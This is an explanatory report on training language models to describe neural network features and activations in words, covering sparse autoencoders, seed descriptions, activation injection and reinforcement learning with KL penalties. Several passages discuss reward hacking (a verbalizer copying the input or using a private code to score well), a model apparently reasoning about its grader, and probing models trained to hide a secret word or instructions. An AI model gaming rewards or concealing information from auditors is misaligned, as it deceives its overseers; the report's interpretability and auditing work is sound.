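# Training language models to describe neural network features in words, with supervised and reinforcement learning

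## What it means to describe a network's features in words

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. It makes this prediction by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. These numbers determine what the model does next, but people can't understand them by looking at them. The field of interpretability studies the insides of neural networks, and one approach is to have a second language model describe the numbers in words. In 2023, researchers did this by prompting an existing model. Since then, they have begun to train models for this task, first on example descriptions and then by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which each attempt receives a score.

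Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that auditors already commonly use one version of this technique before a company releases a model. For example, researchers used it during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

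### Activations, neurons and features

A language model given the unfinished sentence "Whisk the eggs, then add" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, perhaps six here, counting the comma. At each token position the model keeps a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, usually several thousand according to Hugging Face's *J-Space*. The network's layers are a stack of similar processing steps, and each one adds something to the vector, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, so a model with 30 layers computes 180 activations for these six tokens. The activation at "add" in some later layer probably contains information about cooking and about an ingredient or quantity coming next, since the model uses it to predict the next token.

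The network that computes these activations is the target model. Describing its activations normally leaves it unchanged.

Each layer also contains neurons. A neuron takes the vector at one position and outputs a single number, and Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, count the neuron as firing when that number is above zero. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated kinds of input, a property called polysemanticity, so most neurons don't correspond to one concept such as recipes or quantities. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, a pattern of numbers spread across the whole vector that can be present strongly, weakly or not at all.

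A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that searches for such directions. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f(x) is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that direction is present. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt activation plus a penalty on the sizes of the f values, which drives nearly all of them to zero. With invented numbers, the sum for the activation at "add" might be 4.1 times a "recipe" direction, plus 2.7 times a "quantity comes next" direction, plus some weaker terms. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, with dictionaries of up to 34 million directions. On average, fewer than 300 directions were present at any one token, and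 together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One direction responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and also to pictures of it, although the SAE's training data contained only text.

From here on, a feature is a lasting part of the network, either a neuron or an SAE direction, that responds to some pattern in the input. The literature also uses "activation" for the single number a feature takes at a token, but here it means only the whole vector. A feature "fires" when it responds to its pattern.

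### A label for a feature, a description for an activation

Putting a network into words can mean two different jobs, and people often run them together.

*SAGE* (2025) formally defines the task of labeling a feature as finding a text that accurately describes the set of input patterns that make the feature fire. For example, the label "legal clauses", from Feldhus and Kopf's survey, implies that across every text the network could process, the feature fires on legal clauses and nothing else. If the feature also fires on a love letter, that is evidence against the label.

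Each description applies to one activation, at one token in one text. For example, the activation at "add" might be described as "the text is a recipe, and a quantity comes next". The next token needs a new description, and evidence from other texts can't disprove this one.

The two jobs overlap, since anyone with a labelled SAE can roughly describe an activation by listing the labels of the features that fire at a token. But the list may run to hundreds of entries, and it can only contain what the dictionary contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that an SAE's components are labelled later, by inspection, whereas the newer method replaces the dictionary code with an English description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a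 rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the description of the activation already mentioned a rabbit, and the model went on to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. One drawback of free text, which the same team concedes, is that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given phrase, while an SAE label is attached to one known direction.

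Labeling a network's lasting parts is a different task from describing what the network computes at a particular token, and evidence about one does not apply to the other. A method that writes excellent labels may be useless for describing the computation at a given token, and a good description of that computation does not label those parts.

### Why nobody has the right answers

No collection pairs features or activations with correct descriptions, the way a dataset for training a translation model pairs French sentences with correct English versions.

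Features form during training without anyone naming them. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that there are no known true features to compare with the ones an SAE finds. It also cites a result by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features, so even the set of features to label is unsettled. A person can look at the texts on which a feature fires and propose a label, but that label is a hypothesis, and several may fit the same texts. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. Some neurons may also stand for concepts that people have no word for.

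The difficulty is easier to miss with activations, because we can check the description against the text. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) trained a model to describe activations and tried it on a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob. At the token "She", the model described Sarah giving away marbles. This is plainly wrong about the text, but it is harder to judge as a description of the activation. The text doesn't show whether the activation held "Alice" and "apples" and the description got them wrong, or whether it held only something like "a female character gives away counted objects" and the describing model filled in the rest.

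One way around the problem is to create activations for which the correct description is already known. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) say that a key difficulty is collecting a dataset that pairs activations with descriptions, so they generate activations together with questions and answers about them. In their tests, the reading model has to find things the experimenters already know, such as a hidden instruction in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that this limits training to cases where researchers can find out the truth beforehand. Those cases are a small part of what a model computes, and arguably the least interesting part.

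Because there are no known correct descriptions to train on, training relies on example descriptions and a score. In the Anthropic work, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote the examples from the text without access to the activation, so a model that only imitated them would learn to guess what Claude would have written. Training on the score alone can also fail. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues skipped the examples in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the score rose. Using both partly offsets the weaknesses of each. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the model first trains on supervised examples and the score then provides feedback without anyone having to label each new description.

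### The training vocabulary

Supervised fine-tuning uses examples to train a model that can already process language. The model is given an input and the desired text, and training adjusts its weights (its internal settings) to make each next token of that text more probable. The example texts are called seed descriptions, and this supervised stage is called the warm start.

Reinforcement learning needs no desired text. The model writes several descriptions of, for example, the activation at "add". A program gives each one a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring descriptions more probable. Most language models go through some version of this after their initial training, often with rewards derived from people's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction. Here, the reward for a label depends instead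 on how well another model can use it to predict when the feature fires, and the reward for a description of an activation depends on how well another model can rebuild the activation from it.

Left to chase reward alone, a model can drift into strange language. The standard brake is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) defines as a penalty on deviation from a reference model. Training then maximizes

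average reward − β × KL

where KL is the average, over the texts the model writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text is under the trained model than under the reference model. If the two agree on every text, KL is zero. A string that has become a million times more probable than it was under the reference contributes about 13.8 to the average, and β sets how much that costs. The reference can be the model as it stood after supervised training, as in the standard recipe that *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) sets out, or the original model before any of this, as in Chalnev's work.

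Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. The same survey lists it among the documented failures of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Chalnev points out that it could happen with activations because the reward is for text that puts another copy of the model into a similar internal state, not for text that explains what the state means. In the extreme case, the describing model could write out the original prompt word for word. The other copy would then easily reproduce the activation, but a person reading the description would learn nothing new.

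### From prompting to training

This line of work starts with *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), the source of OpenAI's full-stop example. An "explainer" model received tokens together with a neuron's response to each, and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron fires on (Atkinson and Feucht, *Automated Interpretability*, 2024). The explainer was GPT-4, and the neurons belonged to the much smaller GPT-2 XL. To score an explanation, the team had a language model simulate the neuron's responses from the explanation alone, then compared them with the real ones. They did this for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, got an explanation scoring at least 0.8 out of 1, and the vast majority scored poorly. Human explanations were better than GPT-4's. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*,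 published later in 2023, found high error rates even among the explanations that Bills and colleagues had rated most confidently.

The procedure lasted, and other groups soon applied it to SAE features. It also became much cheaper. The research group EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features at $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. But Bills and colleagues only prompted GPT-4 and did not use their score to train the explainer.

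Also in 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt wrote an unpublished proposal for a Consistency Lens, with an architecture much like the one Anthropic later built. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention it in their paper's acknowledgements. Meanwhile, work on single activations used supervised training. *LatentQA* was followed in 2025 by Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, models that take activations as input and answer arbitrary questions about them, and *Predictive Concept Decoders*, in which the answers have to pass through a short list of learned concepts.

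In 2026, Chalnev and a team at Anthropic each introduced reinforcement learning to this task. Each trained one model to turn an activation into text and another to turn the text back into an activation, using a warm start, a reward for accurate reconstruction and a KL penalty. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) credits them with inventing the method independently. Chalnev, who used the open model Qwen3-8B, cautioned that the outputs were often plausible but were usually guesses about the surrounding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic used much larger Claude models, called the pair a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and reported that the descriptions became more informative during training. However, Anthropic's plain-language account, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), warns that the descriptions can be wrong and says that the company's researchers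 look for independent confirmation before fully trusting them.

### Encoders that decode

The words "encoder" and "decoder" have no settled meaning in this literature, and two of the works use them in opposite senses.

| Work | "Encoder" | "Decoder" |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | activation to feature strengths | feature strengths to activation |
| Pan and colleagues | – | activation to text |
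| *Predictive Concept Decoders* | activation to a few concepts | concepts to answers in text |
| Chalnev | text to activation | activation to text |
| *How robust are natural language autoencoders* | activation to text | text to activation |

From here on, this report uses Anthropic's terms to avoid the clash, even when a paper uses different ones. The verbalizer is the model that turns an activation or a feature into text, and the reconstructor is the one that turns text back into an activation.

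To build a verbalizer, developers first collect seed descriptions, from people or from another model, and train the verbalizer to imitate them. They then choose a reward, which depends on whether the output is a label or a description. Neither kind of reward measures the quality of the prose, so they also have to keep the text short and readable. Next, they check whether the rewarded claims are true, and whether the verbalizer is scoring well by other means, such as using a private code or copying text from the input. Last, they test the descriptions on real tasks and decide when to stop training. Bazzani and Mossing found that all their evaluations improved early on, but that extended training then made some of them worse.

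## Collecting descriptions to start from

To train a verbalizer by imitation, developers need thousands of pairs, each made of a feature or an activation and a text describing it. They get the activations by running the target model. Nobody can read activations directly, so whoever writes the descriptions works from the model's input. Crowd workers wrote one large early collection. Today developers mostly ask a language model to write the descriptions, reuse published labels, or set up the data so that they know the answer beforehand.

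### Labels written by people

The main collection of human-written descriptions covers networks that process images. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues built it to train MILAN, a system that labels neurons (*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, 2022). For each neuron, they found the 15 images that made it respond most strongly and highlighted the regions responsible. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, wrote one sentence summarizing what the highlighted regions showed. Existing image captions were unsuitable because each describes a whole scene in a single picture, whereas a neuron may respond to something as narrow as the top edge of an object.

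The collection covers 20,272 neurons in seven networks. Three workers labeled each neuron, for a total of about 60,000 labels. Each label took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08, so the whole collection took roughly 500 hours of work and a little under $5,000 in pay. The project page by Hernandez and colleagues lists 17,000 neurons, but three labels each would make only 51,000, not the nearly 60,000 it reports.

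The workers often disagreed. The team measured agreement with BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, which gives identical texts a score of 1. Each network's average was between 0.17 and 0.27. For one neuron, the three workers wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". None of these is clearly wrong, because one worker named a shape, the others named things that have it, and 15 pictures aren't enough to tell which the neuron responds to.

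A model that learns from such labels by plain imitation tends to write safe, generic text, since "objects" fits almost anything. MILAN counters this by scoring each candidate label d for a set of highlighted regions E:

score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ · log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. Two small models trained on the workers' descriptions estimate these probabilities. MILAN generates 50 candidate descriptions that are likely given the regions and keeps the one with the highest score. When λ is 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between description and regions, or how much more likely the description becomes once the regions are known. Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2 because a value of 1 also penalized common words such as "the" and produced awkward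 text.

Suppose, as an invented example, that "objects" has probability 0.02 both for these regions and for neurons in general, while "splashes of water" has probability 0.01 for these regions but only 0.00001 in general. An ordinary captioning model would pick "objects" because it is more probable for these regions. Using natural logarithms, the formula gives "objects" −3.91 + 0.78 = −3.13 and "splashes of water" −4.61 + 2.30 = −2.30, so the more specific label scores higher.

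The team tested this on four networks that it had left out of training. Agreement with the workers' labels rose on all four. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.34 with plain captioning, and from 0.31 to 0.38 with the new method. MILAN still produced some generic labels, such as "similar color patterns" where a worker had written "sea life". Its labels were also shorter than the workers', averaging 2.7 words compared with 4.5, and less varied, using about 1,000 different words compared with 4,600.

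### Why language models replaced the workers

MILAN is now mainly of historical interest. *CoSy* (2024) notes that the need for a curated, labeled dataset limits the method on tasks outside that dataset. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, call MILAN brittle for the same reason. Their replacement needs no labels and no training. An existing captioning model describes each image that strongly activates a neuron, and GPT-3.5 summarizes what the captions have in common. When they tested labeling methods against the workers' labels, giving every neuron the label "depictions" scored better than any real method. They blame noise in the labels and disagreement among the workers.

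The same change happened with language models. Feldhus and Kopf list 16 studies that describe parts of these models. People wrote the descriptions in only two, both about circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a task together. Most of the others used a GPT, Gemini, Claude or Llama model to write them.

The number of descriptions needed is a more likely reason for not using human labelers than the quality of their work. OpenAI's 2023 study had found human explanations of neurons better than GPT-4's, but at MILAN's rate of pay, three labels for each of the 34 million directions in Anthropic's largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost about $8 million. Describing single activations would take even more labels, because every token of every text produces a new one. People would also have to guess what a network is computing halfway through a sentence, and it isn't obvious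 that they are good at this.

### Asking Claude what a model must be thinking

For the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and recorded the target model's activation at the last remaining token. They gave each shortened text to Claude Opus 4.5 and paired its answer with the activation.

In the prompt, the team asked Opus for the four or five most important features that a language model would use to predict what comes next in a text. ("Features" here means points in a description.) Opus was to concentrate on what the model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. It was to list the most important point first, use about 5 to 15 words for each, and make the final point about the very end of the text. The team also offered ten kinds of point as inspiration, including an unclosed parenthesis that has to close before the statement ends and a list that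 should have three items but so far has two.

They published one text together with its seed. The text describes a purge of officials at the Korean court in 1519. Its last sentence, about a cabinet meeting the following day, breaks off in the middle of the word "Joseon": the meeting "is described in detail in the Annals of the Jos".

First imagine a human-style label. Suppose this text is one of 15 that make some SAE feature fire, all with the last token highlighted. A worker following MILAN's instructions might write "names of Korean dynasties". (This label is invented.) Opus's seed for the activation has five points, shortened here:

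- The title "Annals of the Joseon" still needs the rest of the dynasty's name, which the text has given in full before.
- The story has moved from the arrests to the next day's meeting, so the political events should continue in order.
- The style is that of a formal historical chronicle in the third person.
- Earlier quotations suggest that the account of the meeting will include direct speech.
- The text has to complete the cut-off name before it can start a new clause.

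In the original, every point is longer than the 15 words requested. Unlike the invented label, the seed is largely about what comes next.

Some of the five points are also more reliable than others as descriptions of the activation. The target almost certainly represents the rest of "Joseon" at this token, since it needs that to continue the text. Opus can only guess that the target also represents direct speech coming some sentences later. Opus may also be more capable than the target, which in one case was the older and smaller Claude Haiku 3.5, so it can detect patterns that the target misses.

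Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt deliberately "leads the witness", because it asks Opus to imagine a model's internal processing rather than write a literal summary. They wanted the warm start to resemble the verbalizer's eventual job, and they accept that this brings in unknown biases. To limit these biases, they took about 95% of their NLA training text from the kind of raw text on which language models first train, which contains no assistant character whose motives Opus would have to guess. The rest comes from transcripts of earlier Claude models. They add that they did not study the question carefully.

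This choice leaves the seeds with few activations from conversations or from agents at work, which are the ones auditors mostly want to read. Reinforcement learning needs no seeds, so developers can add conversations at that stage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for the open models they released, taking half of the activations in reinforcement learning from chat data, but they did not do it for the Claude models.

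The seeds still influence the verbalizer after the warm start. Opus wrote in short paragraphs with bold topic headings, and the trained verbalizers still do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* connects this to the KL penalty, whose reference model here is the verbalizer right after the warm start. Any departure from the seeds' style therefore has to raise the reward enough to offset the penalty.

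Bazzani and Mossing used a simpler method. At five positions in each of 100,000 web documents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the two or three points most useful for predicting the next token. The sample descriptions they print from their baseline verbalizer have three paragraphs each, and the last always begins "Final token". Inheriting the seeds' layout is harmless, but inheriting their focus on the next token might not be, because a verbalizer trained on half a million such seeds will probably describe the next token even when the activation also holds something more important to an auditor. Other researchers have deliberately corrupted seeds to find out which errors survive reinforcement learning.

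### Reusing published labels

Developers who want to label SAE features can start from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores features from many SAEs, each with a machine-written label and the texts that activate it most. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained its verbalizer on the site's default labels, which GPT-4o-mini wrote, and treated them as correct at this stage.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked the labels of 200 random features by hand, all from one SAE for Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of the features, the texts that activated them most strongly showed no coherent pattern, so no short label could have been right. Of the other 45, 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label and 22 had an inaccurate one.

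Labels can be poor partly because of the model that wrote them. He and colleagues tested how well another model could use a label to write new text that makes the feature fire. At one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the default labels scored 21%, against 40% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 39% for labels by GPT-5. The advantage was much smaller on the larger Gemma 2 27B, and at one of its layers GPT-5's labels did slightly worse than the defaults. Feldhus and Kopf warn that language models often write labels that are too broad. One default label in He and colleagues' study was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about HTML written to fit this label didn't activate the feature at all, while a text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly.

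Meng and colleagues dealt with this by filtering the labels with a judge model. The judge saw up to 12 texts per feature, with the most strongly activating token marked in each. It rated how consistent the marked tokens were and how specific the label was, each from 1 to 5, and decided which texts the label fitted. A label qualified for training if it scored at least 4 on both ratings and fitted at least seven texts out of eight. The team trained on 12,000 to 48,000 qualifying pairs per SAE, from dictionaries of about 262,000 features. In a hand check of 50 qualifying pairs, the labels generally matched the texts.

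Filtering out bad labels also removes difficult features. Most features in the hand-checked sample had no clear pattern, but the filtered training data contains no such features. A verbalizer trained on this data gets no examples where the correct answer is that a feature has no clear meaning, so it may well invent a neat label for one.

### Planting the answer

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt's LatentQA dataset puts known information into the text, which avoids having to guess what the text means. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains the procedure. A "control prompt" gives the target an attribute, such as a persona or a goal, and the developers record activations while the target processes the prompt. A commercial language model writes both the control prompt and a question and answer about the attribute. For example, the target may have instructions to talk like a pirate,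 and the verbalizer has to answer a question about the assistant's tone. The activations sometimes come only from the user's message or the reply, so the verbalizer can't always rely on activations from the instruction itself.

The answers are still partly guesswork. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reprint an example in which a user asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics in its next response. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the stored answer is that it presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The paradoxes come from the instruction, but the writing model added the claim about curiosity, and the verbalizer learns to produce both. Nobody has checked that even the paradoxes, which are known to be in the prompt, are also present in the particular activation the verbalizer receives.

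A looser version generates questions from ordinary text, without the planting step. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes generating two questions for each text, one about its gist and one about a detail. The prompt required the text to support both answers, but quality control checked only that the records were complete and well formed, and nobody separately verified the answers.

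### Using the text itself as the answer

The cheapest approach uses the text itself as the target, so no person or model has to write descriptions. In PastLens, the verbalizer receives an activation and has to reproduce the previous 1 to 50 tokens, with the number chosen at random. From the activation at "add" in "Whisk the eggs, then add", it might have to produce "eggs, then". For the Activation Oracles, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used a version in which the verbalizer has to produce up to 20 tokens from either before or after the activations. These tokens never include the ones the activations come from, so the verbalizer has to use what the activations contain about the rest of the text.

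Any text supplies unlimited examples of this kind, and the answer is always correct as a record of the text, but it isn't a description. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the usual objection "text inversion", meaning that a model trained to predict nearby tokens can answer by rewriting the text, without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw something similar in models they trained on two million and three million PastLens sequences and then on LatentQA's questions. On one test, these models ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding tokens.

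### Comparing and combining the sources

No writer in any of these collections saw what an activation or feature means. They saw texts or images and inferred the rest.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | What the writer saw | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (MILAN) | $0.08 per label | About 20,000 neurons in image networks | 15 images that activate the neuron | Whatever each worker happened to notice |
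| Claude's points (NLA warm start) | One model call per text | One activation in any text | The text up to that token | Claude's guesses, its style and a focus on the next token |
| Neuronpedia labels | Free, but filtering takes many model calls | Features of published SAEs | Texts that activate the feature | Broad labels or, after filtering, only tidy features |
| Planted answers (LatentQA) | Several model calls per example | Attributes that an instruction can plant | The instruction | Embellished answers, mostly about how an assistant behaves |
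| Surrounding tokens (PastLens) | Only the cost of running the target | One or more activations in any text | There is no writer | Repeating the text |

The choice of source depends on what the verbalizer is for as well as on price, because the sources teach different things. Neuronpedia's labels suit a verbalizer that labels features, Claude's points suit one that describes activations without being asked a question, and planted answers suit one that answers questions.

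Developers also combine several kinds of training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained their Activation Oracles on about a million examples drawn from LatentQA's questions, seven sets of yes-or-no questions about texts, and a task of predicting surrounding tokens. They also tried adding SAE labels, but the results were too mixed to justify the extra complexity. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a system that first learns to reproduce the source text from an activation, then trains on between 200,000 and 951,000 question-and-answer pairs.

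## Teaching a model to read activations by supervised training

To train a verbalizer on pairs of vectors and descriptions, developers need a way to feed a vector to a model that takes text as input. This is easy because a language model already converts its input text into vectors.

### Putting a vector into a prompt

A model looks up each token of its input in a table, which gives a vector called the token's embedding. The model's layers work only on vectors, starting with these embeddings. To insert an activation, developers write a prompt that contains a placeholder token, then replace that token's embedding with the activation before the first layer runs. The rest of the prompt remains ordinary text.

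Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use this method for NLAs. Their verbalizer starts as a copy of the target, so its vectors have the same number of entries as the target's. The prompt tells the verbalizer that it is a meticulous AI researcher, puts the placeholder between two tags that mark a "concept", and asks for four or five snippets of text describing the vector. The verbalizer writes its answer one token at a time, as it would for any prompt.

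Other developers leave the embedding alone and add the vector slightly later. In the Activation Oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, the placeholder is a question mark. The oracle processes the prompt through its first two layers, and then the vector h at each placeholder becomes

h′ = h + (|h| / |v|) · v

Here v is the target's activation, and the bars stand for a vector's length. The fraction rescales v to the length of h. For example, if h has length 50 and v has length 400, the formula divides v by 8 before adding it. This gives activations from different layers, differences between two activations, and SAE directions a suitable length. The rescaling discards the original length of v, so the oracle receives only v's direction.

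Karvonen and colleagues first tried overwriting the placeholder's vector, as Pan and colleagues had done for LatentQA. During training, the placeholders' vectors at the point of injection grew to 100,000 times their normal length. Overwriting discards what the model computed there, which may be why training didn't keep those vectors small. Adding the injected vector to the placeholder's vector instead solved the problem. But overwriting can work too, since the team used it in its Claude Haiku 3.5 version, one layer earlier and with a fixed scale.

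### How large the vector should be

For NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to a fixed length. Their rule of thumb is to use the 75th percentile of the target's activation lengths at the chosen layer, measured over a large corpus. This is much longer than a typical embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers with little change until it reaches layers that can interpret it, but they haven't studied this carefully.

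To find the rule, the team trained two verbalizers at each of several scales, one on correct descriptions and one on randomized ones. The second can learn the style of its descriptions but can't learn anything from the vector, so the gap between the two final losses roughly measures how much information the first gets from the vector. The team chose the scale with the largest gap. The verbalizer turned out to be sensitive to this choice, and the team weakly recommends learning the scaling during training instead.

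Meng and colleagues found that SAEVerbalizer, which labels SAE features, is much less sensitive to the scale of the injected vector. They add the feature's direction, scaled to a chosen fraction of the average length of the vectors at the layer where they insert it. On one test, fractions from 0.1 to 1 all scored between 53% and 56%, and the score fell sharply only at 0.01, to 16%. The difference may come from where the vector is inserted. Meng and colleagues insert each direction at the layer it came from, where the model already uses such vectors, whereas an NLA verbalizer receives a vector from a middle or late layer at its first step.

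### The training loss

Suppose a training pair consists of a vector v and a description with tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The loss for this pair is

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, v, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for language models, computed only on the tokens of the description. If the description is "city names", and the verbalizer gives "city" a probability of 0.5 and then "names" a probability of 0.8, the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 = 0.91. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. The loss compares the verbalizer's words with the writer's words, but doesn't check either against what the activation contains.

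Developers can leave some or all of the model's original weights frozen. Karvonen and colleagues train a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a frozen model. They can switch the adapter off to use the same model as the target, so they don't need to store millions of activations. Training took 10 hours on one H100 GPU for Qwen3-8B and 90 GPU-hours on the newer H200 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Meng and colleagues train only the layers after the injection point, because changing the earlier layers would change the space in which the SAE's directions have meaning.

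### Labels from a direction alone

Neuronpedia's labels come from texts that make each feature fire, whereas a trained verbalizer writes a label given only the feature's direction, the d in the SAE's sum.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer, took Neuronpedia's labels as the correct answers, and held out 1,550 features for testing. They compared the trained verbalizer with a simple nearest-neighbour baseline, which finds the training feature whose direction is most similar to the new one and copies its label. A verbalizer that can't beat this baseline has probably learned little more than a lookup table.

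The scoring resembles OpenAI's 2023 method. A second model predicts the feature's responses from the label, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real responses, multiplied by 100. Li and colleagues trained the verbalizers only on SAE features, but also tried them on whole activations and on differences between two activations.

| Method | Held-out features | Whole activations | Differences |
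|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Trained Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Trained Llama 3.1 70B, vectors aligned first | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Nearest neighbour, any layer | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Nearest neighbour, same layer | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
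| Neuronpedia's labels | 43.3 | – | – |

The trained Llama 3.1 8B beat the nearest neighbours in every column. It also scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from, which Li and colleagues attributed to noise in Neuronpedia's labels. A verbalizer can't predict random mistakes, so over thousands of examples it tends to learn what the labels have in common. The team examined 100 cases in which a judge model had found no similarity between the verbalizer's label and Neuronpedia's, and judged the verbalizer to be at fault in only 27. They attributed most of the others to bad reference labels, inconsistent judging or features that rarely fire.

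Trained on only 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the full training set), the Llama verbalizer reached 71% of its final score for similarity to Neuronpedia's labels. This was 93% of the score that the better nearest-neighbour method reached with all the data. Qwen3-8B, trained on the same small set, reached only 35% of its own final score, which was lower than Llama's.

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has "privileged access" to its own internals, meaning it can learn to explain them better than another model can. The 70B model's larger size didn't make up for the difference, since it did worse than the 8B model on the 8B model's features. But the team also trained a version of the 70B model after fitting a map that converts the small model's activations into the ones the large model produces for the same text. This version matched the 8B model on SAE features and recovered much of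 the loss on whole activations. So part of the advantage comes from a model and its copy using the same directions for the same things. Llama 3 8B, which was trained separately but is closely related, also scored almost as well as the target's own copy.

Meng and colleagues trained SAEVerbalizer in 2026 on three sizes of Gemma 3, using the filtered Neuronpedia labels. A judge model then assessed whether each new label agreed with the reference. Their best verbalizer, the 27B model with directions from layer 16, agreed on 56.1% of features that had passed a strict quality filter. Agreement rose to 80.5% for features near the start of the dictionary, which the SAE is trained to prioritize when rebuilding activations.

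Most of the improvement came from the first 1,500 examples, which raised the 27B model's agreement with the references from 1.2% to 41.3%. The remaining 46,500 added only 15 points. With 12,000 examples each, the 1B, 4B and 27B models reached about 15%, 35% and 49% for layers roughly a quarter of the way through each network. Agreement was lower for later layers, falling to 20% at layer 53 of the 27B model. This may be because injecting a direction later leaves the verbalizer fewer layers to turn it into words. But each layer also has its own SAE, and some SAEs may be harder to label.

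The trained verbalizer also worked on a smaller SAE for the same layer, with 65.9% agreement, which suggests that it hadn't just memorized one dictionary. To use it on other models, Meng and colleagues fitted a linear map from their activations to those of the 27B model. For the 1B model's features, this worked slightly better than a verbalizer made from the 1B model itself (17.4% against 14.7%). For the 4B model's features, it worked worse than a verbalizer made from the 4B model (32.1% against 39.4%). A stronger model can thus describe a very weak model's features better than the weak model can, despite the weak model's privileged access to its own activations.

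Agreement with a reference label is an imperfect measure of accuracy. For example, one feature fires on the word "forever", and its Neuronpedia label is "lasting, enduring, eternal states". The verbalizer wrote "forever", which is better. All these percentages also come from features whose reference labels had passed a quality filter, so they are weak evidence of what the verbalizer writes for other features.

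### Answering questions about activations

Karvonen and colleagues trained their Activation Oracles on 600,000 examples of token prediction, 336,000 yes-or-no questions and 64,000 questions from LatentQA. They took activations from three depths of the target model and varied how many they supplied.

They then tested the oracles on facts that the input text doesn't contain. The Taboo test uses 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations while each copy responded to a demand to reveal the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. It was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. On a test with hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of this kind. In 97% of cases, it also correctly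 inferred which gender a model had learned to assume for its user. On one of the three tests, however, researchers did better than the oracle without looking inside the model, by starting a sentence such as "The secret is" and having the model finish it.

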